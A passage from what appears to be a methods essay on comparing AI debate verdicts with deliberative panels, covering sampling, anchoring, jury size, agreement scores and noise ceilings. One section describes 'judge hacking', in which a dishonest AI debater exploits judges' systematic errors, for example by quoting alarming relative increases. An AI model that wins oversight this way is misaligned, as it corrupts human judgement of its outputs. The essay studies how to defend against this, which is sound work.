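Questions that many people can already answer are less useful. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that people can make oversight look better than it is by relying on their own knowledge where they have it and deferring to the AI elsewhere. Recording baseline answers shows how much the judges already knew. In the consultancy arm, the AI should argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so that judges who always defer to it are right only half of the time. Judges and panelists should also report their confidence. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong, so a panel's growing confidence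 over a weekend is not evidence that it is right.

Researchers can partly check judgements on some value questions without knowing the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants an employer ought to call back, but most people agree that the name shouldn't affect the decision. A debate study could do the same by naming the lonely customer in Alice's case and changing only that name between two versions of the transcript and the booklet. If support for the chatbot proposal depends on the name, something is wrong with the judgement. This test can reveal a prejudice that the judges and the panel share, but only if researchers suspect it in advance.

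## Matching debate judges to deliberating panels

A gap between the debate verdicts and a panel's views may only reflect differences between the people in each group. One way to prevent this is to use two separate groups that are as alike as possible. Another is to have the same people judge a debate and then deliberate. That removes any difference between the groups, but giving a verdict first may affect what people think after deliberating.

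### Recruiting people who would do either task

Many people who would read a debate for five minutes would not spend a weekend deliberating. In the first survey for the 2023 chatbot forum, only a third of the 4,082 Americans said they were interested in taking part. If researchers drew judges from the whole sample and deliberators from the interested third, they would partly be comparing the general public with people who like discussing policy.

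They can avoid this by asking for consent before assigning anyone. The invitation describes both tasks, with the dates and payment for each, and people enrol only if they would accept either. Participants then answer the first survey, and a computer randomly assigns them to an arm. It can randomise separately within each combination of party, education and baseline view, so that, for example, Republican graduates who support the chatbot proposal are split evenly between the arms.

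Matching debate judges to the panels makes the comparison fair, but people who would spend a weekend on policy may read a debate more carefully than the crowdworkers who would probably judge debates in practice. Recruiting an extra group of judges for the short task alone would show how much this matters.

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how a comparison can mislead when groups start with different accuracy. It collected 507 human judgements on factual claims in five conditions, which ran as separate experiments with average pay of between £10.40 and £19.63 an hour. In the debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the condition where judges would later discuss the debate in groups, it rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and before any discussion. Up to that point, judges in both conditions had done the same task, reading a debate alone. The group condition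 was about five points more accurate after the debate, even though the debate condition had improved by about five points more. With about 100 people in each condition, chance could easily explain both differences.

### When more people leave one arm

Random assignment makes the arms alike only at the start, because more people may drop out of one arm than the other. In the chatbot forum, 41% of the Americans invited to deliberate completed the second survey, compared with 61% of the control group. A side-by-side study would probably have a similar gap, because a weekend of deliberation is easier to abandon than a short reading task.

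Unequal dropout biases the results when it depends on people's opinions. Suppose 400 people, split evenly over the chatbot proposal, are randomly assigned to the weekend. If 20% of the opponents and 40% of the supporters fail to finish, 160 opponents and 120 supporters remain. Opposition among them is 57% even if nobody has changed their mind.

Late assignment prevents some of this. Researchers can ask everyone in week 4 to confirm that they are still free and then, just before the booklets go out, assign only those who confirmed. People whose plans have changed then leave before they know which task they would have had. Researchers should also send the second survey to everyone they assigned, including people who never joined a discussion, and pay people separately for completing it.

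Researchers can then analyse the results in two ways. Comparing everyone assigned to each arm preserves the random assignment but understates the effect of deliberating, because it includes people who didn't deliberate. Comparing only those who completed their task comes closer to the effect of the deliberation weekend, but the groups are no longer random. The study should report both results. A one-point difference between them would make dropout a minor worry, while a ten-point difference would leave the gap between debate and deliberation uncertain by about that much.

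Excluding people for inattention raises the same problem. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They removed some people at random to balance the judges' starting beliefs, which does no harm. They also removed people who failed an attention check or finished quickly, and both of these happen after people have seen the debate or the consultant. If consultancy bores people more than debate does, the exclusions leave a more patient group in the consultancy condition.

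No calculation can fully correct for losing many participants. If 280 of 400 deliberators finish and 71% of them oppose the proposal, the figure for all 400 could be from 50% to 80%, depending on what the missing 120 would have concluded. The extremes are implausible, but researchers have to rule them out by argument because they have no data on those people.

### Weighting judges to match the panel

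When the judges and panelists differ in known ways, researchers can give more weight to judges from underrepresented groups. This is essential with archived polls, where nobody assigned people to the two procedures at random. The table shows an invented example with too many Democrats among the judges.

| Party | Share of panel | Share of judges | Judges who support the proposal | Weight per judge |
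|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Republicans | 30% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Independents | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |

Each weight is the group's share of the panel divided by its share of the judges. Raw support among the judges is 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 50, or 64%. Weighted to match the panel, it is 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 50, or 56%, so the composition of the sample alone accounts for eight points. If 60% of the panel supported the proposal after deliberating, support among the judges would be four points higher than the panel's before weighting and four points lower after it.

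Education and baseline view matter as well as party. Education may affect how people follow a written argument, and the baseline view is probably the best predictor of the later one. Three parties, three levels of education and three baseline views (against, undecided and for) make 27 combinations, and with 400 judges some of these would have very few judges. The usual solution is raking, in which a program adjusts the judges' weights to match the panel on party, then on education, then on baseline view, and repeats the cycle until all three match.

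Baseline views matter partly because they may change how debate affects people. In the debate condition of Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by 24 points (from 20.0% to 44.4%) among judges who held a false general belief about the topic, and by 8.5 points (from 61.7% to 70.2%) among those who held the true one. Neither change is significant on its own after correction for the number of tests, and people who start lower have more room to improve. But if the pattern is real, a sample in which 80% began with the true belief would have gained about 12 points instead of 16. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, by contrast, most of debate's lead over consultancy came from judges with mainstream beliefs. Because starting beliefs affected the two experiments differently, researchers can't assume a standard correction for them.

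Weighting assumes that the Democrats among the judges respond to arguments as the Democrats on the panel do, and a Democrat who takes paid surveys every day may not. It also reduces precision, because a few people count for more. With the weights in the table, 400 judges provide about as much information as 343 unweighted ones. Researchers should weight only by answers collected before assignment, since anything measured later, such as confidence after the debate, may be affected by the procedure.

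With an archived poll, weighting by baseline view can also hide a change in public opinion. If opposition to the chatbot proposal has fallen since 2023, giving the remaining opponents extra weight will reproduce the old starting point but not the circumstances in which people held those views. Researchers should therefore check the unweighted answers for drift before applying weights.

### Using the same people twice

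If everyone judges a debate on Friday and deliberates over the weekend, the same people are in both groups, so comparing the groups requires no weighting. The design is also more precise, because people who are unusually hostile to chatbots are hostile both times, and their hostility cancels out of the difference. If people's ratings after the debate and after the weekend correlate at 0.6, and we ignore the clustering of opinions within discussion groups, 160 people who did both tasks would measure the average difference as precisely as 800 people divided equally between the tasks. The real advantage is smaller, because a study with different people in each task can use the baseline survey to compare judges and deliberators who started with similar views.

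Asking the same people twice also shows how many changed their minds, which two separate groups can't reveal. If 70% of people oppose the proposal on both Friday and Sunday, perhaps nobody switched sides, or perhaps 15% switched in each direction. This matters because the target Irving and Askell set in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is what one person would conclude after much longer thought. If 30% of people would reverse their quick verdicts after a weekend, those verdicts are a poor guide to their considered views, even if the percentages match.

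The verdict may become an anchor. Someone who declared Bob right on Friday may look for reasons to keep agreeing with him. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments that found anchoring and confirmation bias in both jurors and professional judges. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that these biases also distort the human feedback used to train AI systems, but that researchers have rarely applied work on the biases to judgements of open-ended text. Anchoring usually refers to a bias in numerical estimates. Sticking to one's own earlier verdict is a related effect, and its size here is unknown.

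The debate can also influence the weekend more directly, because people who have read Alice's and Bob's arguments will repeat them in their small groups. The panel's view is then no longer independent of the debate. Both effects would probably make the verdicts and the later views agree more than they should.

### What the group condition can and cannot show

In Carro and colleagues' group condition, the same people gave verdicts on a debate before and after a typed chat of three to ten minutes with a small group and a neutral coordinator. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judging from the percentages, six of the 127 people switched to the correct answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence still rose, from 65.8 to 71.1 on a 100-point scale.

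Few people changed their answers. Anchoring could explain this, but the few minutes of chat may also have given people no new information. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone had given a verdict before the discussion began. Even the 11-point gain from the debate in this condition is not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118).

The condition falls far short of extended deliberation. The participants had no briefing booklet, no experts to question and no time to look anything up, and the claims were factual. The result is a reason to doubt that a short chat improves debate verdicts, but it is little evidence about the effect of a weekend of discussion.

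### Measuring the effect of an early verdict

To measure anchoring, some people have to deliberate without judging first. The table shows a design with three randomly assigned groups and invented results for the chatbot proposal.

| Group | First task | Opposed after it | Second task | Opposed after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Read a debate and give a verdict | 60% | Deliberate | 64% |
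| Reading first | Read a debate without giving a verdict | Not asked | Deliberate | 68% |
| Deliberation first | Deliberate | 71% | Read a debate and give a verdict | 70% |

The answers after the first task give a clean comparison between different people. Debate leads to 60% opposition and deliberation to 71%, a gap of 11 points. With only the verdict-first group, researchers would have seen 60% and 64%, a gap of four points. The reading-first group helps explain the seven-point difference between these gaps. Reading the debate beforehand lowers the panel's final opposition by three points, and giving a verdict lowers it by another four. The groups have to deliberate separately, or the arguments from the debate would spread to people who had not read it.

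Running both orders and averaging the results, a common remedy for such effects, wouldn't cancel them here. The gap is four points in one order and one point in the other, so any average of the two is far below 11. People who have deliberated for a weekend are no longer the kind of judge that AI debate relies on. The reversed order is still useful for testing whether a debate can change views that people still hold after a weekend of discussion.

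The trouble with this design is that it needs many participants. Testing whether an early verdict changes the outcome of deliberation means comparing two separate groups, deliberators who judged first and deliberators who did not, so the precision of the result depends on the size of each group. Measuring this effect as precisely as the 800-person study measures the main gap would take 400 deliberators in each group. The design would then no longer have the smaller sample that made using the same people attractive.

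Splitting the questions between the two tasks avoids part of the problem. A random half of the participants would judge debates about chatbots and then deliberate about voting, while the other half would do the reverse, so nobody would give a verdict on a proposal before deliberating on it. Farrar and colleagues' experiment in New Haven used a similar arrangement to study formal discussion. All the proposals on a topic have to go to the same task, since a verdict on one chatbot proposal could influence views on the next. Everyone also has to attend the weekend, so this is an expensive way to recruit debate judges.

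For most studies, the main comparison should therefore use different people for the two tasks, assigned after they have agreed to do either one. After completing Sunday's survey, a random half of the deliberators can also read a debate and give a verdict. This takes about five minutes per proposal and cannot affect the main result. Researchers should analyse that half's later surveys separately, because the debate may have changed their opinions.

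### One judge, many judges or a jury

A deliberative poll averages the private ratings of several hundred people. Its natural counterpart is the average rating of many judges who have each read a debate alone. Comparing the panel's percentage with a small jury's majority vote would be a mistake because they are different quantities. The table assumes that 71% of judges oppose the chatbot proposal after a debate, the same share as in the panel, and that juries form at random and vote without discussion.

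| Judges behind each verdict | Verdicts against the proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 7 | 89% |

Majority voting enlarges whatever lead one side has. Comparing the juries of seven with the panel would show an 18-point gap even though the two groups have identical opinions.

The same arithmetic explains much of the most encouraging result for juries. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 juries of three from people who had read the same debate but had no contact as a jury. The majority verdict was correct in 43.1% of the juries before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, a gain of 19 points, while the same 216 people gained only 13 points individually. When accuracy is close to 50% and errors are unrelated, a majority vote of three turns each point of individual improvement into about one and a half, which almost exactly accounts for the difference. The juries reached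 more correct verdicts than single judges would have, but their members did not learn anything extra from the debate.

Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, a gain of only two correct verdicts across 72 juries. Confidence-weighting already had a two-verdict lead before anyone had read the debate. On value questions, it would also give more influence to people who are merely certain. The main comparison should count everyone equally, as a deliberative poll does.

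Juries help less when their members make the same mistakes. Irving distinguishes systematic error in human answers from noise, which a procedure can overcome by collecting enough answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives a formula for errors that judges partly share. If the errors of K judges correlate at ρ, the variance of their combined error is [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K times that of a single judge. With seven judges and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.4, the same reduction that two and a half independent judges would give. The study's best jury of three was correct 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single AI judge outperformed the panel, because the weaker judges' votes were largely redundant and diluted its own.

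People are more varied than language models, but human judges who read the same transcript are still exposed to the same misleading arguments. Researchers can estimate the effect of this shared exposure by comparing juries whose members all read the same transcript with juries whose members read different debates on the same proposal.

### The argument for diverse juries

Konstantinos Voudouris (a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI), Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue for varied juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Judge hacking means learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of making the better case. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk.

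The mix of people on a jury could matter more than their number, as an invented example shows. Suppose Bob has learned to quote alarming relative increases, which always fool a third of people and never fool the rest. He fools a single judge 33% of the time and a random jury of three 26% of the time. If every jury contains exactly one susceptible person, he never wins this way. But if two-thirds of people are susceptible, a jury that mirrors the population has two of them and always gets it wrong. Diversity therefore protects against a weakness only when a minority has it and the organisers choose people who differ in it. Mixing Democrats and Republicans would do little if both groups have the same difficulty with percentages.

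So far, the direct evidence on diversity in these debates comes from AI judges. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed different models and personas, but fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of copies of one model. In the uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than judges in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%), and those who had been right changed more often than those who had been wrong. The researchers call these results preliminary. They varied models and personas together, so either could explain the benefit, and they did not test voting in diverse panels.

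AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* leaves most of these questions open, including whether pooling several people's responses improves the training signal, whether people should discuss an output before rating it, and whether more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that it yields fewer ratings. But the agenda assumes that the quality of every output is knowable in principle. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. A diverse jury is a plausible remedy for bias, but when values are contested it only determines which side has more votes, and a 2–1 verdict hides a disagreement that the panel's percentages would show.

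A study should therefore compare the panel with the average of many individual judges. It should separately report how often a single judge sides with the panel's majority, since a system that uses debate may have only one judge per question. Researchers can also form juries by combining existing verdicts, some at random and some with a fixed mix of parties or baseline views. They can then test whether juries side with the panel's majority more often than single judges do, and whether mixed juries do so more often than random juries of the same size.

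Testing juries that discuss the debate before voting would require a separate study arm. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from discussion among human judges, although they cite Navajas and colleagues (2018), who found that one minute of discussion in small groups improved on independent individual judgements. In *Waiving jury deliberation*, Poama (2020) argues that the reliability of deliberation in real juries is so uncertain that it calls for humility. Until the evidence improves, the money for this arm would be better spent on adding deliberators to the panel.

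## Scoring agreement

The completed surveys give researchers three figures for each question: support at baseline, after debate and after deliberation. There are several reasonable ways to combine these into a score, and the resulting scores can conflict even on a handful of results, so researchers should choose which scores to use before they see the data.

The table gives invented results for three questions. In these examples, the judges and the panel start with the same views, everyone picks a side, and, for now, there is no sampling noise. The table uses percentages because they are easier to follow, but the main measure should be average ratings on the 0-to-10 scale, and the scores work the same way with those.

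| Question | Baseline support | After debate | After deliberation | Debate shift | Deliberation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% | 48% | −8 | −12 |
| B | 70% | 74% | 71% | +4 | +1 |
| C | 45% | 40% | 55% | −5 | +10 |

The next table scores the debates against the panel's conclusions. The last column shows how well the baseline views alone would have predicted those conclusions.

| Score | Debate | Baseline views alone |
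|---|---|---|
| Same majority side as the panel | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average distance from the panel | 7.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Mean squared distance from the panel | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| Same direction of shift as the panel | 2 of 3 | No shift |
| Correlation with the panel's shifts | 0.34 | No shift |

The debates predicted where the panel ended up no better than a survey of people who had read nothing. A researcher who reported only the direction of the shifts could still call this a moderate success.

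### Comparing final views

The simplest score counts the questions on which the judges and the panel have the same majority. It shows whether someone who follows the majority would make the same decision either way. But it treats 51% and 90% support as the same result, and 51% and 49% as different ones. It also counts a match in the debate's favor even if the debate didn't change the judges' views.

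Some agreement is also due to chance. Suppose the judges support 32 of 40 proposals, and so does the panel. Even if their choices were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 68% of the proposals, because both would support 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would oppose 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 28 of the 40 (70%), kappa is (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

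Kappa doesn't correct for the opinions people already held. If a panel starts by supporting 20 proposals and opposing 20, then changes sides on two of each, its baseline majorities match its final ones on 36 of the 40 proposals. Predicting the final verdicts from the baseline majorities alone would therefore give a kappa of 0.8.

Basic kappa also counts every disagreement equally, however far apart the labels are. In a check reported in *Beyond Polarization*, four people labelled 40 statements from a deliberation as opposing, neutral or supportive. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.40. A measure that penalises opposite labels more than neighbouring ones was higher, at 0.56, because most disagreements involved the neutral label.

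Measuring the distance in points between the judges' average view and the panel's avoids both the arbitrary line at 50% and the problem of near misses. But a small distance isn't impressive if the baseline was already close. On question B, the debate ended three points from the panel, while the baseline was only one point away.

Correlating the two sets of final views across questions has the same weakness, because popular proposals tend to stay popular whatever people do between giving their first and final views. *The Delta Gap* (2026) gives an extreme example from cell biology, where models predict how active each gene will be after researchers alter a cell. On one dataset, the predicted and observed activity correlated at 0.977, but the predicted and observed changes in activity correlated at only 0.076. About 99% of the genes hardly responded, so a model could predict their activity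 well without any information about the alteration's effect.

The problem also arises with opinions. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate the responses of 59,508 people in 62 countries to 11 climate-related interventions. They compared the simulations with two simple statistical models. The language models' errors in predicting people's responses were only 1.07 times as large as the statistical models' errors, but their errors in estimating how much each intervention changed those responses were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.10).

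Li and Ji also tried choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual responses. The same prompting method did this best for all three language models, but it made the estimates of effects worse in eight of nine cases. Developers who chose a debate format because its final verdicts were closest to a panel's would run a similar risk.

### Improvement over baseline

A score of final views therefore needs to include the baseline as a rival predictor. One way to do this is:

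improvement over baseline = 1 − (mean squared distance from debate to deliberation / mean squared distance from baseline to deliberation)

A score of 1 means the debates led exactly to the panel's views, 0 means they ended as far from those views as the baseline, and a negative score means they ended further away. Because the distances are squared, a debate that ends half as far from the panel's views as the baseline on every question scores 0.75, not 0.5.

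In the example, the debates end 4, 3 and 15 points from the panel, so their mean squared difference is (16 + 9 + 225)/3, or 83.3. The baseline is 12, 1 and 10 points from the panel, so its mean squared difference is (144 + 1 + 100)/3, or 81.7. The score is 1 − 83.3/81.7, or about −0.02, even though the debates moved opinion in the panel's direction on two of the three questions.

Question C accounts for most of the failure, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. With unsquared distances, the debates would miss by 22 points in total and the baseline by 23, for a score of +0.04. Both scores are close to zero, but someone who chose between them after seeing the results could report either a small success or a small failure. An advantage of squared distances is that researchers can estimate and subtract the part due to sampling noise.

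The formula should use the judges' own baseline, which shows how close they would have been to the panel's final views if they had kept their first opinions. The panel's baseline has an unfair advantage as a predictor because, if the panel happens to include too many supporters of a proposal, its baseline and final views will probably both be too high.

A side-by-side study can also use harder rivals. In the earlier five-arm example, the debate arm ended five points from the panel on the chatbot proposal. Its improvement on this one question depends on the rival:

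| Rival to the debate | Distance from the panel | Debate's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline view | 15 points | 0.89 |
| Survey-only arm, second survey | 12 points | 0.83 |
| Briefing-only arm, second survey | 7 points | 0.49 |

### Comparing shifts

To test whether debate moves people the way deliberation does, researchers can count the questions on which both shift opinion in the same direction. This count is easy to explain, but it treats a one-point shift the same as a twenty-point shift. On question B, the panel shifted by only one point. If the true shift was one point and sampling noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about one panel in three would have shifted the other way by chance.

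Two shifts can also have the same direction but very different sizes. Online companies face a similar problem when they use short experiments to predict long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists at a workshop knew about this problem. Most thought the direction of an effect rarely reverses. In one analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But the size can change considerably. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by only 2.5% later. Sigerson and colleagues note that agreement on decisions may be an easier test than accuracy about size.

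The score for direction also needs a baseline. If the judges and the panel each become more supportive on 80% of the questions, they will agree on about 68% by chance. Researchers should also count how often the survey-only arm moves in the panel's direction, because a news story can shift opinion in every arm.

The correlation of shifts across questions reflects their size as well as their direction. It shows whether the proposals that gain most from deliberation also gain most from debate. Hewitt and colleagues used the same comparison for chatbot conversations, so a debate study could compare its result with theirs.

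A correlation is unaffected by any influence that shifts all the questions equally. If debate shifts three proposals by +2, +4 and +6 points and deliberation shifts them by −6, −4 and −2, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the shifts are in opposite directions on every proposal. The correlation is also 1 if every shift from debate is twice the shift from deliberation. Researchers should report the average shift in each arm alongside the correlation.

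### Spread, party and individual people

Averages also don't show changes in the spread of the ratings. The study again needs to compare these changes with those in the survey-only arm, where opinions may converge without any discussion.

Researchers should compare the change in spread question by question. *Beyond Polarization* also covers a 2022 forum that Meta held in 32 countries about the metaverse, a set of virtual spaces. Among people who deliberated, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) rose on 28 of 71 questions and fell on the other 43. In the control group, it rose on only two. The median changes were much less striking, at −4.0% for people who deliberated and −6.8% for the control group, so an average would have hidden that deliberation increased disagreement on many questions.

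The change in the partisan gap shows whether Democrats and Republicans move closer together, but not which party moves. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans initially support a proposal. Debate lowers Democratic support to 60%, while deliberation raises Republican support to 50%. Both procedures narrow the gap from 30 points to 20. But if the parties are equally large, debate lowers overall support from 55% to 50%, and deliberation raises it from 55% to 60%.

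None of these scores shows whether individuals changed places. *Beyond Polarization* measures this reordering with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people before and after:

tau = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

For example, three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they later give 4, 6 and 9, all three pairs of people keep their order and tau is 1. If they give 6, 5 and 9, two pairs keep their order and one swaps, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.

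| Forum | Questions | Median tau after deliberation | Median tau in control group | Questions with lower tau after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 32 countries | 71 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 |
| 2023, 4 countries | 44 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 |

Deliberation increased reordering on almost every question, but only modestly. Judging by the 2023 medians, about 66% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69% in the control group. People in the control group only answered the survey twice, yet they reordered pairs nearly as often.

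*Beyond Polarization* interprets the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. That is plausible, but careless answers would also lower tau, so a debate that confused its judges could produce the same tau as a careful deliberation, even if opinion moved in the opposite direction. Tau is most useful for checking how a shift came about. If debate raises everyone's rating by a similar amount while deliberation changes who agrees with whom, the two procedures probably work differently, even when their average shifts match.

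### Reliability and the noise ceiling

So far, the examples have treated the measured shifts as exact. Each is really an estimate of a true shift, the one that the procedure would produce in the whole population. The reliability of a set of shifts is the share of the variance across questions that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of true shifts / (variance of true shifts + sampling variance)

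Suppose the true shifts have a standard deviation of five points. If the debate arm's noise has a standard deviation of three points, as in the earlier example, its reliability is 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74. If the panel is smaller and its noise has a standard deviation of five points, its reliability is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.50.

Noise makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. If the errors in the two arms are independent of each other and of the true shifts, they add nothing on average to the covariance, the top half of the correlation formula. But they do increase both variances, whose square roots form the bottom half. Since each observed variance equals the true variance divided by the reliability,

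observed correlation = true correlation × √(debate reliability × deliberation reliability)

The true correlation can't be higher than 1, so the expected observed correlation can't be higher than √(0.74 × 0.50), or about 0.61. This limit is the noise ceiling, and a typical study would reach it only if debate reproduced the panel's true shifts perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.40 would correspond to a true one of about 0.66. Any single study can land somewhat above or below its ceiling by chance.

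To estimate reliability, researchers can split an arm at random into two halves, calculate the shifts in each and correlate them across the questions. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* does this with participants in a perception experiment, repeating the split 1,000 times. The correlation needs correcting because each half contains fewer people than the full arm. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full arm is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.5 implies a reliability of 0.67.

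In the deliberation arm, researchers should assign each discussion group as a whole to one half, because people in the same group influence each other. They should also keep judges who read the same debate transcript in the same half. The ceiling then reflects chance differences in which groups formed and which debates the AI systems produced, but not a slant in a booklet that everyone read.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this can fail badly when reliability is low. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) applied this standard correction to two measures of how hard images are for an AI model to learn. In 70 of 100 image categories, the corrected correlations were larger than 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation. The largest was about 24,000, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. The paper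 also proves that estimating the reliabilities from separate data doesn't solve the problem.

Their remedy is to correct the correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by cautious, high estimates of them. In a simulation with 500 units, this more than halved the mean squared error. A debate study will have far fewer than 500 questions, so the main result should be the observed correlation and its ceiling, and any corrected figure should be secondary.

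Noise also lowers the improvement score. Suppose the panel's true views are typically five points from the baseline, and the debates reproduce them exactly. If sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points in each group, it adds 12.5 (6.25 + 6.25) to both mean squared distances, raising the debates' from 0 to 12.5 and the baseline's from 25 to 37.5. A perfect debate then scores about 0.67 instead of 1. Subtracting 12.5 from both distances corrects this, but if deliberation barely changed anything, the corrected distance from the baseline may be close to zero, which makes the score unstable again.

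### When both arms share a baseline

The formula for the noise ceiling assumes independent errors. That assumption fails if researchers survey one baseline sample and subtract its results from the final views in both arms. If this sample overstates support for the chatbot proposal by three points, both shifts come out three points too low. On another question, both may come out too high. The two sets of shifts then correlate even if neither procedure changed anyone's mind.

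The false correlation can be large. Suppose opinion never changes and the baseline sample, the judges and the panel are separate groups of equal size, each with a sampling variance of v. Each estimated shift is the difference between two groups, so its variance is 2v. The baseline error appears in both shifts, which gives them a covariance of v. The expected correlation is therefore about v/2v, or 0.5, even though opinion did not change.

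Adding questions does not remove the error from shared noise. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows this for online experiments at Netflix. The covariance of two estimated effects equals the covariance of the true effects plus a term for shared noise. That term shrinks with more people per experiment, but not with more experiments.

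In cell biology, *Diversity by Design* (2025) found that a biased control group could make a crude prediction look good. The prediction was the same for every genetic alteration, but it correlated well with the observed changes because researchers had measured both against that control.

Giving each arm its own baseline solves this. In a side-by-side study, everyone answers the first survey, so researchers can subtract each group's baseline from its final views. If the judges happen to include too many supporters, the panel's estimated shift is unaffected. Hewitt and colleagues' comparison also had separate baselines, because the chatbot users and the poll participants were different people.

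The problem can return when researchers subtract the survey-only arm's shift to remove the effect of outside events. If they subtract the same figure from both the debate and deliberation arms, its error enters both results. But if they subtract nothing, a news story that moves both arms could look like agreement. They can avoid both problems by randomly splitting the survey-only arm and using one half to adjust the debate shifts and the other to adjust the deliberation shifts. However, each half is noisier than the full arm, which lowers the noise ceiling.

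Sigerson and colleagues describe a check that would catch mistakes of this kind, in which researchers randomly reassign people's treatment labels, so that there are no real effects, and run the analysis again. A debate study could do this within its survey-only arm by labelling some people "judges", others "panelists" and the rest "controls". Over many reshuffles, the correlation of shifts should average about zero, and an average of 0.5 would mean that the analysis is creating agreement.

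### Agreement in only one party

Debate can match deliberation for the country as a whole but only for one party. In this invented example, the parties are equally large:

| Group | Baseline support | After debate | After deliberation | Improvement over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 52% | 50% | 0.99 |
| Republicans | 40% | 38% | 46% | −0.78 |
| Everyone | 55% | 45% | 48% | 0.82 |

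Although the overall score is high, at 0.82, Republicans moved away from the view that Republicans on the panel reached. A system built on these verdicts would represent the considered views of Democrats much better than those of Republicans.

This pattern is realistic enough to check for. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects on whole samples, but only weakly with differences between groups, such as those defined by gender or ethnicity.

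Researchers should therefore calculate the improvement score and the correlation of shifts separately for each party. Li and Ni recommend deciding before the analysis which conditions to average over and which to report separately, because averages can hide reversals. In their tests of language models, one model trailed another by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average, a lead of 6.4 points, hid this reversal.

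Each party's score needs its own noise ceiling, because a party that makes up a third of an arm has about three times the sampling variance of the whole arm. With the earlier figures for debate, that party's reliability would be 25/(25 + 27), or 0.48, compared with 0.74 for the whole arm. A lower correlation among Republicans could therefore be due only to the study including fewer of them.

Groups defined by baseline view need more care. Some people who rate a proposal 9 out of 10 are having an unusually favourable day, so the group's next ratings will tend to be lower even if nothing happens in between. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the change in a score is always correlated with its starting value, usually negatively. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* explains that this correlation is about −0.71 even for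 two sets of unrelated random numbers.

At the 2023 forum, the median correlation between people's baseline ratings and their later changes was −0.56 among deliberators and −0.53 among controls, so most of the apparent softening of strong views happened without deliberation. If a debate study compares only the initial supporters in each arm, both arms will probably show support falling, which will look like agreement. Researchers should subtract the change among initial supporters in the survey-only arm, again using a separate half for each comparison.

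### Showing that a gap is small

A study may find no statistically significant difference between debate and deliberation because it is too small to detect one. Suppose 65% of 100 judges and 71% of 100 panelists oppose the chatbot proposal. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point gap includes zero, so the gap isn't significant, but the interval runs from about −7 to 19 points, so the data are also compatible with a difference as large as 19 points. If researchers treated a non-significant result as agreement, they could make debate look better by recruiting fewer people.

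An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the largest gap they would consider unimportant, for example five points in either direction. They then run two tests, one for each direction, to see whether they can reject a gap of five points or more. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points.

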